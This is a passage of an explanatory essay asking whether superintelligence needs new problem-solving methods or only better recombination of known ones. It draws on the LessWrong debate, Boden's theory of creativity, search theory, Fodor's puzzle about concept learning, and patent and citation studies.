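# Does superintelligence require new problem-solving methods, or only new combinations of known ones?

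## What is the dispute about?

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, though definitions differ in detail. People who think AI may reach that level disagree about what it would take. Some expect that it would have to solve problems in ways nobody has thought of. Others expect that it could get there by combining known methods on a scale that no person or institution can manage.

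A version of this argument took place in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, had written that large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) had "never done anything important". He said they had memorised more than any human could, yet had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. Abram Demski, who works on similar theory, replied with a public question, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025). He summarised Wyeth's view as the claim that the models can solve unseen problems by standard methods but cannot do novel research. Demski himself thought it plausible but not certain that they could produce new insights.

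Demski offered two pieces of evidence and claimed little for either. The first was a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on a step in a synthesis and had searched the internet without success. The chemist then asked a language model, which gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the set-up that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed somebody had published it, but searched again using its details and found nothing. The second was an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. As Demski admitted, people already knew the answer, so the experiment could not show a model adding to human knowledge.

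Much of the later discussion concerned what would count. Wyeth granted that the line was not sharp, but said that a proof of any open conjecture would count unless someone had constructed the conjecture for the purpose, and gave the general standard as "conceptual knowledge production". The evidence has changed greatly since then. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's model Claude to prove the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that two mathematical organisations had confirmed the proof. But an old conjecture can be proved without anyone forming a new concept, so the same proof may count by Wyeth's example but not by the general standard.

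### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Part of the trouble is that people can mean two things when they ask whether superintelligence needs something new. They may be asking whether the finished system must solve problems by methods that nobody had before, or whether building it requires AI techniques that nobody has yet.

Whether a system was built with new techniques and whether it solves problems in new ways are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose an engineer trains a standard neural network in the standard way to sort lists, then finds that it sorts them by a procedure that isn't in any textbook. The network's method is new even though the engineer used only known techniques to build it. Conversely, someone could invent a new kind of computer and use it only for long division, which is a known method.

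Milder cases of a program outdoing its maker are decades old. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) recalls the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s, which learned to beat him. The artist Harold Cohen wrote AARON, a program that makes coloured pictures, and rated himself a first-class colourist but AARON a world-class one. Boden used such cases against the saying that computers can do only what their programs tell them to. A program does determine what the computer can do, but its author need not know everything it can do.

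A person can consistently believe both that a superintelligence will have to find new methods and that today's techniques are enough to build it. Someone else can believe that thoroughly combining known methods would be enough for superhuman performance, but that no current technique can produce a system that combines them well enough.

### What counts as new

A method is a repeatable way of solving a class of problems. In a proof by induction, for example, you show that a statement holds for the number 1 and that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next, so it holds for every whole number from 1 up. Gradient descent, the main method for training modern AI, reduces an error by repeatedly changing each adjustable number slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. Recombination means solving a problem by joining or adapting already known methods and concepts.

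New concepts are harder to define. The most workable test counts an idea as a new concept if people can state it only at length in the old vocabulary and if naming it makes many solutions much shorter. The derivative in calculus passes this test. Without it, anyone discussing the speed of a falling stone at a single instant has to describe, every time, the value that the average speed approaches as the time interval shrinks. Naming that idea reduces many problems about speeds, slopes and tangents to a line or two. "Even number larger than a dozen" fails the test because giving it a name would shorten hardly any solutions. Some cases remain unclear because "at length" and "much shorter" are matters of degree.

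Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity searches within the rules of an existing style or theory, as David Cope's program Emmy does when it composes new pieces in the manner of Bach or Mozart. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a small road that the driver didn't know existed, although it was always on the map.

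Transformational creativity changes the rules that determine which ideas are thinkable. Boden's example is the chemist Kekulé's work on the structure of benzene. Under the old rule, all organic molecules were basically open strings of carbon atoms, so benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string be open, which made the field of aromatic chemistry possible.

Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Some theorists go further and treat transformation as a form of exploration, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden replies that exploration leaves all the starting rules unchanged, whereas transformation alters some of them. If these theorists are right, an AI that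 only searches might still reach the deepest kind of novelty, given a large enough space to search.

An idea can also be new to the person who has it without being new to the world. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but Boden still considers the girl creative. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before.

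It is usually possible to find out what a twelve-year-old girl has read, but much harder to find out what a language model was trained on, because its training text includes so much of what people have published. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) raised the possibility that some of the models' rising examination scores might only show that the questions had been in the training data. The chemist's second search was an attempt to rule out the same possibility. But in another case, discussed under Demski's post, a check suggested that the system had seen related work. The system had arrived at a hypothesis that a laboratory had verified but not yet published, which looked like independent discovery. One participant then found an article suggesting that the team had published a related finding and had given it to the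 system.

The claim that a superintelligence must find methods nobody had before concerns historical novelty. Controlled experiments mostly test for psychological novelty, meaning that a method is new to the model, because the experimenters need to know the right answer beforehand. The Paris experiment is a typical example.

### How developers make and run a current model

In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas was the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people but the hardest for machines. Any computer can combine two ideas, but choosing the valuable combinations requires rich knowledge of the world and its culture, which no AI system had at the time. Language models now acquire such knowledge from text.

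A developer starts with a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, and has it guess the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to improve the guesses. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text and has had no other training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places the foundations of this approach between 2017 and 2020. In those years, researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found that larger models trained on more data reliably improve.

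The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers first used it to reward answers that people liked, which turned base models into usable assistants. They then began to reward correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 developed useful habits this way without being shown them, including backing out of a failed line of reasoning and checking their own work. One point in dispute is whether the training creates such habits or only makes more frequent what the base model could already do.

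Many in the industry hoped that skill gained on checkable problems would carry over to messier ones, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* lists doubt about that hope among the reasons excitement cooled during 2025. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives reinforcement learning a larger part in what followed. METR recalls the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking in April 2025 why systems that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made "a single new discovery". By August 2026, METR was reporting novel discoveries in many domains. It suggests one possible explanation, that developers had moved from training models on what humans wrote to training them directly against the real world.

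What a trained model can do also depends on how people run it. Current systems write out a long chain of thought before they reply, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them generating and comparing several answers within that chain. It reports that one model, s1, scored substantially higher on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computing time per answer, with no change to its training.

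Developers also run models as agents. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It can run a program or search for a document, read the result and decide what to do next. Several agents can share a job. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code assigns parts of a task to other agents, which research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating with one another.

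### The main positions

The software writer Jon Udell, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), holds that there are very few genuinely new ideas and methods, and that most creative acts recombine known ones. Udell did not expect language models to supply the rare exceptions. Someone who shares his premise could go further and argue that a system far better than people at recombining known methods would surpass them without any new ones. A participant in the discussion of Demski's question doubted that human insight is so different from recombination. According to this participant, mathematicians often think up five half-baked generalisations, reject four, find that the fifth fails too, and notice a useful trick among the failed attempts.

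The opposing view is that some problems can be solved only with new concepts, which cannot be produced by combining old ones. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), published before the Riemann proof was confirmed, takes a position between the two. Its two authors consider spotting an unexpected connection between subjects a form of creativity, and one at which AI is strong. They had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a mathematical problem, but they were confident that one eventually would.

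Part of the dispute is about how to build superintelligence. In a 2023 interview quoted in Willison (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that the language models of the day were not a path to it. He likened them to "extremely flexible, fuzzy, compressed search engines" and thought they lacked the ability to plan. Others reply that existing techniques are enough, given more computing power and more training. A third possible view is that present techniques can't produce superintelligence directly but can produce AI that invents the missing ones.

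Some forecasters don't give a single answer for all kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates software tasks that are easy to check and need little "novel ideation" from other work. Its author made a forecast only for reasonably difficult tasks of this kind, expecting that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at ones that involve years or even decades of work.

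Finally, some people doubt that the question has a definite answer. One of them told Demski that it is hard to see exactly what a novel insight is, since "any example can be argued against", and asked for an example, or for a novel insight that Demski had personally had.

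## Can recombining known parts produce a new method?

One way to get a definite answer would be to find something that recombination can never reach. The LessWrong post *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (Heninger, 2024) attempts this with an analogy from algebra. The span of a set of vectors is everything you can get by scaling them and adding them together. Two non-parallel arrows lying flat on a table can be combined to reach any point on the tabletop, but no point above it. Heninger defines the span of the set of ideas as every thought anyone has had, plus every recombination of those thoughts or their parts. In Heninger's view, people can sometimes think of something outside this span, but neural networks cannot.

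The evidence about people is historical. There were once no thoughts and now there are many, so living things must have enlarged the span at some point. The evidence about networks comes from their design. Each layer combines numbers from the layer before and passes the result through a simple function, so Heninger concludes that the output only recombines the design, the training data, the current input and perhaps some random numbers. Heninger would be surprised if, by 2050, a system that had seen only photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism, one that had learned to fit classical physics invented quantum mechanics, or one that had learned to prove theorems in Euclid's geometry invented hyperbolic geometry, in which many parallels to a line pass through the same point.

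The algebra fits networks less well than it seems to. The simple function between layers bends its input, which stretching and adding never do, and this lets a large enough network approximate practically any smooth relation between inputs and outputs. Whether an input is "inside the data" is also a poor guide to whether a network can handle it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) uses a standard definition, on which a new example counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of the training examples. As the number of dimensions grows, the chance of that falls towards zero unless the number of examples grows exponentially. A photograph has a dimension for every pixel, so by this definition a successful image classifier is nearly always working outside its data.

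Heninger's idea is closer to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls hyperpolation. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, defines this as estimating a function at points outside the subspace that contains the data, as when all the known points lie on a line and the point to be estimated is off it. Mathematicians can already do this in one setting with analytic continuation, which extends a smooth function on the ordinary number line to the plane of complex numbers. Heninger answers that in most of Ord's examples somebody has supplied the extra dimension, whereas an inventor has to find out what it should be.

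### Every proof and every program is a combination

The more general objection to the span claim is that combining known parts can produce too much. A formal proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. With suitable axioms, the only rule needed is to conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length. If it ran long enough, it would reach every proof that anyone could find from those axioms.

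Combining a programming language's basic instructions can produce a function that none of them performs alone. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of combinatory logic, a language with just two basic instructions, S and K. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, applies the first to the third, applies the second to the third, and then applies the first result to the second. Neither instruction simply returns its input, but the combination S K K does. For any input x, S K K x becomes K x (K x), which becomes x. Longer strings of S and K can do arithmetic, play chess or calculate anything else a computer can.

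The compositional closure of a set of parts is everything that can be built from them. The closure of the alphabet includes hyperbolic geometry and every other idea anyone has written down. If everything in a closure were mere recombination, nobody would ever have had a new idea, and people would have no advantage over machines. So we can't tell whether an idea is new just from whether a system can reach it, because the answer also depends on which parts we are starting from.

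Strong chess programs began to advance the pawn at the edge of the board in the middlegame more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters later learned to do it too. Heninger considers this a recombination of moves, which the machine found by calculating more sequences than a person can. But it was new compared with the strategies players already knew. Heninger concedes that if a search through some larger set could always replace creativity, lacking creativity "would not be much of a restriction".

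The post's reply is that the larger set may be hard to identify or far too big to search. Before the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua typically had a few hundred signs for use with their families and no common language. A school for deaf children enrolled 40 pupils in 1977 and 400 in 1983, and by 1986 the pupils had created a language with its own grammar. Heninger argues that so few children could not have searched the possible gestures in under a decade. This is a good argument against blind search, but it does not rule out that children's brains already favour certain kinds of grammar, which would leave them far less to search. So it matters how much work a search takes and what can reduce it.

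### What the search costs

Blind recombination can be close to useless even when every part of the solution is known. Suppose a field has 1,000 known methods and one particular chain of five solves a problem. Any method could come at any step, so there are 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible chains. A computer that checks a million chains a second would take about 32 years to go through them all.

If the searcher gained no new methods but could judge the existing 1,000 well enough to narrow them to 20 at each step, always including the right one, it would have 20⁵, or 3.2 million, chains to try. That would take 3.2 seconds.

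Alternatively, the searcher could stay blind but gain one new concept that bundles three of the steps into one. The solution is then three steps long and the list of methods has 1,001 entries, so there are about 10⁹ chains, which take about 17 minutes to check. The concept doesn't put any new solutions within reach, because the searcher could already have used the three steps separately. If the searcher has both advantages, and the new concept is among the 20 plausible options, only 8,000 chains remain.

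The searcher still has to find the concept. There are 10⁹ possible bundles of three methods, and trying each one as a building block would take at least as long as the original search. The search is faster if the right three steps also solve a smaller problem, because a blind search can find them there in 17 minutes. A searcher who remembers them as a unit can then solve the five-step problem in another 17 minutes, for a total of just over half an hour instead of 32 years.

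Recognising partial progress helps in a similar way. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, imagine a search through 100 successive two-way choices, in which only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths leads to a solution. Halfway down, 1,000 points carry a visible mark, and the solution lies beyond one of them. A searcher who first finds all the marks and then starts afresh from each needs about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ steps at worst, over 500 billion times fewer than trying every path, even though 999 of the marks are misleading. They suggest that in mathematics, a lemma that looks useful could serve as such a mark. In the five-step example, a searcher who could tell after each step whether it was correct would need at most 5,000 checks.

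### Levin's bound

The general theory of such searches goes back to *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, a 1973 article by the Soviet computer scientist Leonid Levin. It considers problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a proof of limited length. Trying every possibility solves them all, but the time this takes grows exponentially. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a small amount of added time. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this result too abstract and straightforward to publish, and agreed to support publication only if Levin included another result.

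The algorithm, as Hutter describes it, runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. Shorter programs get more time, with a program of ℓ bits getting a 2^(−ℓ) share. If such a program can find an answer and have it checked in t steps, the whole search takes at most 2^ℓ × t steps. Each extra bit therefore doubles the limit. The search can take up to about a million times t for a 20-bit program, and up to about 10³⁰ times t for a 100-bit program.

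Hutter's own algorithm is a fixed and fully known procedure that can, in principle, produce methods nobody has discovered. It searches through proofs for better programs and runs the best one it has found. Take the multiplication of two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The school method needs about 2n³ operations, and a faster known method needs a number that grows like n to the power 2.81. In 2002 nobody knew whether n² log n was possible. If a method that fast exists, along with a proof that it works and is that fast, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long as that method, plus a start-up period, even if nobody has discovered the method. However, the start-up period grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls the resulting bounds "tremendous".

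Such a search needs guidance to be practical. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) guided it with an estimated probability for each possible next step instead of program length. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, divides the length of each path by its probability and explores the paths with the smallest result first. They proved that it finds a solution of length d and probability p in at most d/p steps. Always following the most probable path has no such guarantee, because if one branch continues forever with probability one half, the search never reaches a solution with probability one quarter.

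In the five-step example, the limit is 5 × 10¹⁵ steps with 1,000 equally likely options and 1.6 × 10⁷ with 20. These figures are five times the earlier ones because the bound also allows for every partial chain. A language model already assigns probabilities to what comes next, and these can serve as the measure of what is plausible. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving with Bounded Language Model Queries* (2026) uses them this way, applying Levin tree search to steps of a model's reasoning.

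By the same formula, the search can take far longer if the searcher thinks a correct step is unlikely. Suppose the searcher gives four of the five steps a probability of one in 20 each, but gives the remaining one only one in a million. The limit rises to 8 × 10¹¹ steps, which would take about nine days at a million a second, instead of 16 seconds. A blind guess would have done better on that one step, with a chance of one in 1,000. If the searcher gives it a probability of zero, the guarantee disappears. This is the best version of the span claim that I can see in the mathematics, and it is a claim about habit. Training could leave a system able to write down an unprecedented step but almost certain never to try it.

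### Measuring a concept in bits

Each extra bit needed to describe a solution doubles the number of chains a blind search has to check. Picking one method out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A five-step solution therefore takes about 50 bits to write down, and a blind search has to check about 2⁵⁰, or roughly 10¹⁵, chains. With the new concept, the solution takes 30 bits, and the search has to check about 2³⁰, or roughly 10⁹, chains.

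By this measure, a concept is worth naming when the name saves more bits across all the solutions that use it than its definition takes. Defining the bundle takes 30 bits because the definition has to list three steps. For one problem, the definition and the shortened solution total 60 bits, more than the original 50. For two problems that both use the bundle, the total is 90 bits instead of 100, and for ten it is 330 instead of 500. A concept as widely used as the derivative saves many times the bits needed to define it.

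The measure depends on the vocabulary you start with. Kolmogorov's version is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Rule and Piantadosi point out that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes this length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. That constant hardly matters for a library of solutions, but for a single short idea it can outweigh the difference in length being measured. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description. People can show that a concept shortens the solutions they know, but they usually can't prove that the old vocabulary had no equally short way to express them.

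### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

Heninger assumed that people can leave the span. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that they cannot do so by learning, and he restated the argument at a 2005 symposium (transcript in Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005, *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*). He held that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it, and that the learner has to state the hypothesis in concepts she already has. On this view, she can never learn a basic concept, meaning one that is not made up of others, and Fodor thought most everyday concepts were basic.

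A typical laboratory experiment illustrates his point. A participant sees shapes, some of which the experimenter calls "daxes", and works out that a dax is anything small or red. She could test that hypothesis only because she could already think "small or red". She has learned what a word means, but she can't think anything she couldn't think before. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, since no program written in Python lets the language express something it could not express already.

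By 2005 Fodor believed he could do without the disputed premise about basic concepts. To test whether "bachelor" means "unmarried man", you have to think about unmarried men, and anyone who can think about them already has the concept. It follows that nobody can learn any concept, simple or complex. Fodor thought experience might still trigger concepts in some way other than learning, much as a young bird imprints on its parent, so he did not conclude that all concepts must be innate.

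This argument applies to neural networks as well as brains. A network's design fixes which settings of its adjustable numbers are possible, and training only selects among them. If selecting from a fixed set of possibilities can't yield a new concept, then neither networks nor children can learn one. Anyone who uses the argument against machines needs a separate reason to exempt people.

### Learning to count

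The developmental psychologist Susan Carey answered Fodor with a mechanism she called bootstrapping. Carey (2004) worked it out for the positive integers. A child first memorises "one, two, three, four" as a list of words, most of which mean nothing to her. Separately, the child learns which collections "one", "two" and "three" describe. Then she notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one more object. She concludes that this holds for the whole list, and the words that meant nothing to her get their meanings from their places in it. Carey (2014) claims that such learning can increase expressive power, which Fodor thought impossible.

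Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, replied with a story about twins. Fran and Jan can both recite the numbers up to nine and know what the first three mean. Both draw Carey's conclusion, which Rips et al. (2008) stress is a generalisation from examples and not a proof by induction. Fran then learns to count in the usual way, but a parent teaches Jan a list that starts again after nine, so that she calls ten cookies "none" and both 11 and 21 cookies "one". Jan still obeys Carey's rule, because adding a cookie always takes her to the next word. Yet she has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle, while the integers go on for ever.

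The rule produces the integers only for a child who already knows how to continue the list without limit, and that knowledge is most of what the theory was meant to explain. Neither twin knows how either list continues, so they aren't choosing between the two lists when they draw their conclusion. This makes the problem different from the ordinary one, that any set of examples fits several conclusions. The objection seems right about where the concept of an endless sequence comes from, but the analogy still helps Fran, who can now work out what "seven" means without anyone showing her seven things.

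The philosopher Georges Rey raised a different objection. He argued that children could express the integers all along, and that bootstrapping only makes the ability available for use. Carey replied that this makes having a concept "unproblematic, but empty", since nobody denies that people have the potential to form the concepts they later form. The same complaint can be made about the closure argument when someone uses it to show that no idea is ever new.

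### Learning as writing programs

Later researchers made the process explicit by treating a concept as a small program and learning as the search for a good one. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) uses this approach to model how children learn number words. The model has to find a recursive program, one that uses itself as a part. To count a collection, the program sets one object aside, counts the rest and gives the next number word. A learner that prefers short programs is also somewhat less likely to make Jan's mistake, because starting again after nine usually takes an extra instruction. But the researchers supply the basic operations, so a follower of Fodor can say that the concept was in the closure from the beginning.

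Rule and Piantadosi accept this but deny that it matters. People can understand and operate systems such as combinatory logic, which can express every possible computation. If concepts are computations, the human mind already has all the expressive power it could gain, so learning must consist of something else.

Their account of it begins with limited memory. A mind that can hold only five symbols at once cannot form an idea that takes six, however long it thinks. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the same idea with just two symbols. The mind can now think something it could not think before, and it gained this ability through ordinary learning. Every actual mind and machine has such memory limits, though Fodor had set them aside as theoretically uninteresting.

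They also ask how much of a concept a learner has, rather than whether the learner has it. This amount is the information in the concept minus the information the learner still has to get from outside. For example, the text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. A plain word processor can produce it only if a typist supplies nearly all of those bits. If the word processor also has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the typist needs to supply only the order in which to press them, which takes about 57 bits. Both programs can produce exactly the same texts, but the second already contains almost all of the book and the first almost none.

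That difference can be negative. Rule and Piantadosi suggest relativity as a possible case, because a bias towards Newton's picture of space and time may make the theory harder to learn than its length alone would imply. Similarly, a searcher with the wrong instincts needs 20 bits to pick out the one-in-a-million step, while a searcher with no instincts needs only 10.

Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, disputes the circularity itself in Fodor's argument. Fodor assumed that anyone who thinks of something must have the ability to think of it. But people sometimes do things by luck that they have no ability to do, as when a beginner sinks a long putt. A learner that generates hypotheses at random may hit on one it could not have produced on demand, and by storing that hypothesis under a name, it gains the ability to think of it. Rule and Piantadosi note that this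 reply covers only learners that rely on chance.

One part of Fodor's argument still holds. *Fodor on concepts* (2013) notes that learning from examples requires an existing space of hypotheses, and that even the philosopher W. V. Quine, who wanted to assume as little innate knowledge as possible, agreed. The starting point could be as small as the combinators S and K, but then useful ideas have very long descriptions and a blind search for them is hopeless. A learner with less built in has to learn more from experience or search more.

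### Kind or degree?

For a system that cannot express everything, going beyond the known parts differs in kind from recombining them. Assuming Euclid's axioms are consistent, a program that only derives consequences from them will never arrive at the axiom that defines hyperbolic geometry, however much computing power it has. A program that can also rewrite axioms can reach that axiom by altering one of Euclid's. Transformation, in Boden's sense, is then a move outside one closed system that stays inside a larger one.

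An AI agent that can write and run its own programs can express any computation, so it has no such boundary apart from its limits of memory and time. For that agent the difference is one of degree, but each added step makes the search a thousand times longer. A computer that checks a million chains a second covers about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them in a century, which is enough for the five-step problem. A six-step problem would take it about 32,000 years. Making the computer a million times faster would let it solve problems only two steps longer in the same time.

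The concept that bundled three steps also cut the search by a factor of about a million, so a fast enough machine could have solved that problem without it. Speed is less able to make up for a missing concept when solutions are longer. A chain of ten steps gives a blind searcher 10³⁰ possibilities. Good judgement that leaves 20 options per step cuts this to about 10¹³, which the computer could search in four months. At 20 steps, the same judgement leaves about 10²⁶, which would take some three trillion years. To solve such a problem, the searcher needs even sharper judgement, some way to recognise progress, or concepts that make the solution shorter. Known parts are enough to express the answer, but a searcher that cannot find better ways of organising them will take too long to reach it.

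## How much of human discovery has been recombination?

Human researchers face the same difficulties in searching for solutions, so their record is a baseline for judging machines. If people made most of their discoveries by combining known parts, then requiring more than that of an AI may set a standard that even the greatest human researchers never met.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, reports an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one could be broken down into a combination of parts. He adds that this holds even for discoveries that Boden would call transformational, such as Einstein's special theory of relativity. But the test may be impossible to fail, since any idea is a combination if its parts are small enough. It is more informative to count how often new parts appear, using a list of parts that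 somebody drew up for another purpose.

### Two centuries of patents

The US patent office keeps such a list, made up of about 161,000 technology codes. Its examiners use the codes to label what is new in an invention. One code, for example, covers measuring or testing equipment that uses superconductors above 30 kelvin. If no existing code fits, the office creates one and adds it to any earlier patents it also describes.

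*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes grew at similar rates. After that, new codes became much rarer, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing at similar rates. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents had a new combination of codes, and the rest reused an existing one. The share of patents with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

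The codes are an imperfect measure of new ideas. They cover only what is novel about an invention, and they don't measure its quality. If the office divided technology into broader categories, more inventions would look like repeats. It could also record a new principle as an unfamiliar combination of old codes, or create a new code for a minor refinement. The slowdown after 1870 is good evidence that inventors mostly reuse recognised kinds of parts, but weaker evidence that they seldom form new concepts.

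Chemists can describe a drug by its functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms that give a molecule certain properties. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, found that 79% of new anti-allergic drugs between 1990 and 2010 combined known functional groups in new ways, while 13% introduced a new group. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups were worth more, judging by the stock market's response to their patents, and later patents cited them more often. But every functional group is an arrangement of known atoms, so if we count atoms as the parts, all of these drugs are combinations of known parts.

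### Where new parts come from

The economist W. Brian Arthur holds that people build all technologies from earlier ones. A jet engine, for example, contains a compressor, a combustion system and a turbine, each a technology with its own parts. *An -ology of technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Arthur's later book on the subject, asks whether anyone had seriously doubted this.

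In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) defines a radically new technology as one that achieves a purpose through a principle not used for that purpose before. In the 1930s, people detected distant aircraft by listening for them. Radar was radically new because it instead sent out radio pulses and picked up their echoes. By this definition, James Watt's steam engine was only an improvement, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine and kept the same principle. Watt's engine still mattered enormously to the economy, so an invention can be very important without being new in this sense.

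A principle always uses some natural effect, which people have to discover first. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), Arthur says that technologies sometimes capture newly discovered phenomena, which then become parts for further technologies. For example, someone in 1894 could have written that some invisible rays pass through flesh but not bone, but nobody had a reason to believe it until Wilhelm Röntgen's experiments with X-rays the following year. Some of the new parts in human technology therefore came from observing the world, and rearranging earlier ideas would not have shown which combinations were true.

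### More combinations than anyone can test

Even without new discoveries, the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled research on how agricultural stations cross existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Each of n ideas can pair with n − 1 others, giving n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which 1% of pairs of ideas yield a useful new idea. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, including 6,076 untried ones, which yield another 61. Growth looks roughly exponential for five rounds. From the sixth round on, each round produces so many ideas that the total from all previous rounds is negligible by comparison.

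The explosion depends on someone testing every pair. If researchers can test only 5,000 pairs per round, they will add 50 useful ideas per round, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not the supply of potential ideas.

The supply is even larger if ideas can have more than two ingredients. With 300 ingredients, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) showed that if outstanding combinations are rare enough, the economy grows only exponentially even when the number of combinations tried doubles with each new ingredient.

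These models assume that combination produces new ideas, so they can't be evidence that it does. They do show that if it does, a searcher that could test far more combinations than people can, or choose better ones, could outpace people without any new kind of part. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom Teng quotes, emphasized choosing, saying that to create "consists precisely in not making useless combinations".

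### What highly cited papers combine

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for the choices that lead to success in science. They recorded which pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. To find out how often each pair would occur by chance, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. They then scored each pair by how far its real frequency was above or below chance. In 1980, for instance, papers that cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* also cited *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and *Life Sciences* much less often.

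They called a paper highly conventional if its middle-ranking pair scored above that of the typical paper. A paper counted as having unusual pairs if at least a tenth of its pairs occurred less often than chance. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited within eight years. For papers published from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
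| **Highly conventional** | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| **Less conventional** | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful mixture was also rare, appearing in 6.7% of papers. In *Recombinant Search*, Bardhi and Callander (2026) derived a similar pattern from a theoretical model in which researchers do best by combining a novel idea from one field with a familiar idea from another.

The journals a paper cites together are a very indirect sign of the ideas it combines. Two papers in the same journal can contain ideas that nobody has ever joined, and authors may cite work that had no part in their thinking. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. Anyone judging the *Principia* by its sources would have missed the calculus. Citation counts measure attention, which is only loosely related to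 how new an idea is.

### Joining ideas or replacing them

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, argue that breakthroughs come from replacing dominant ideas, and that combining distant ideas makes such replacement less likely. Their example is a microwave oven with a built-in television, which would be novel but replace neither appliance.

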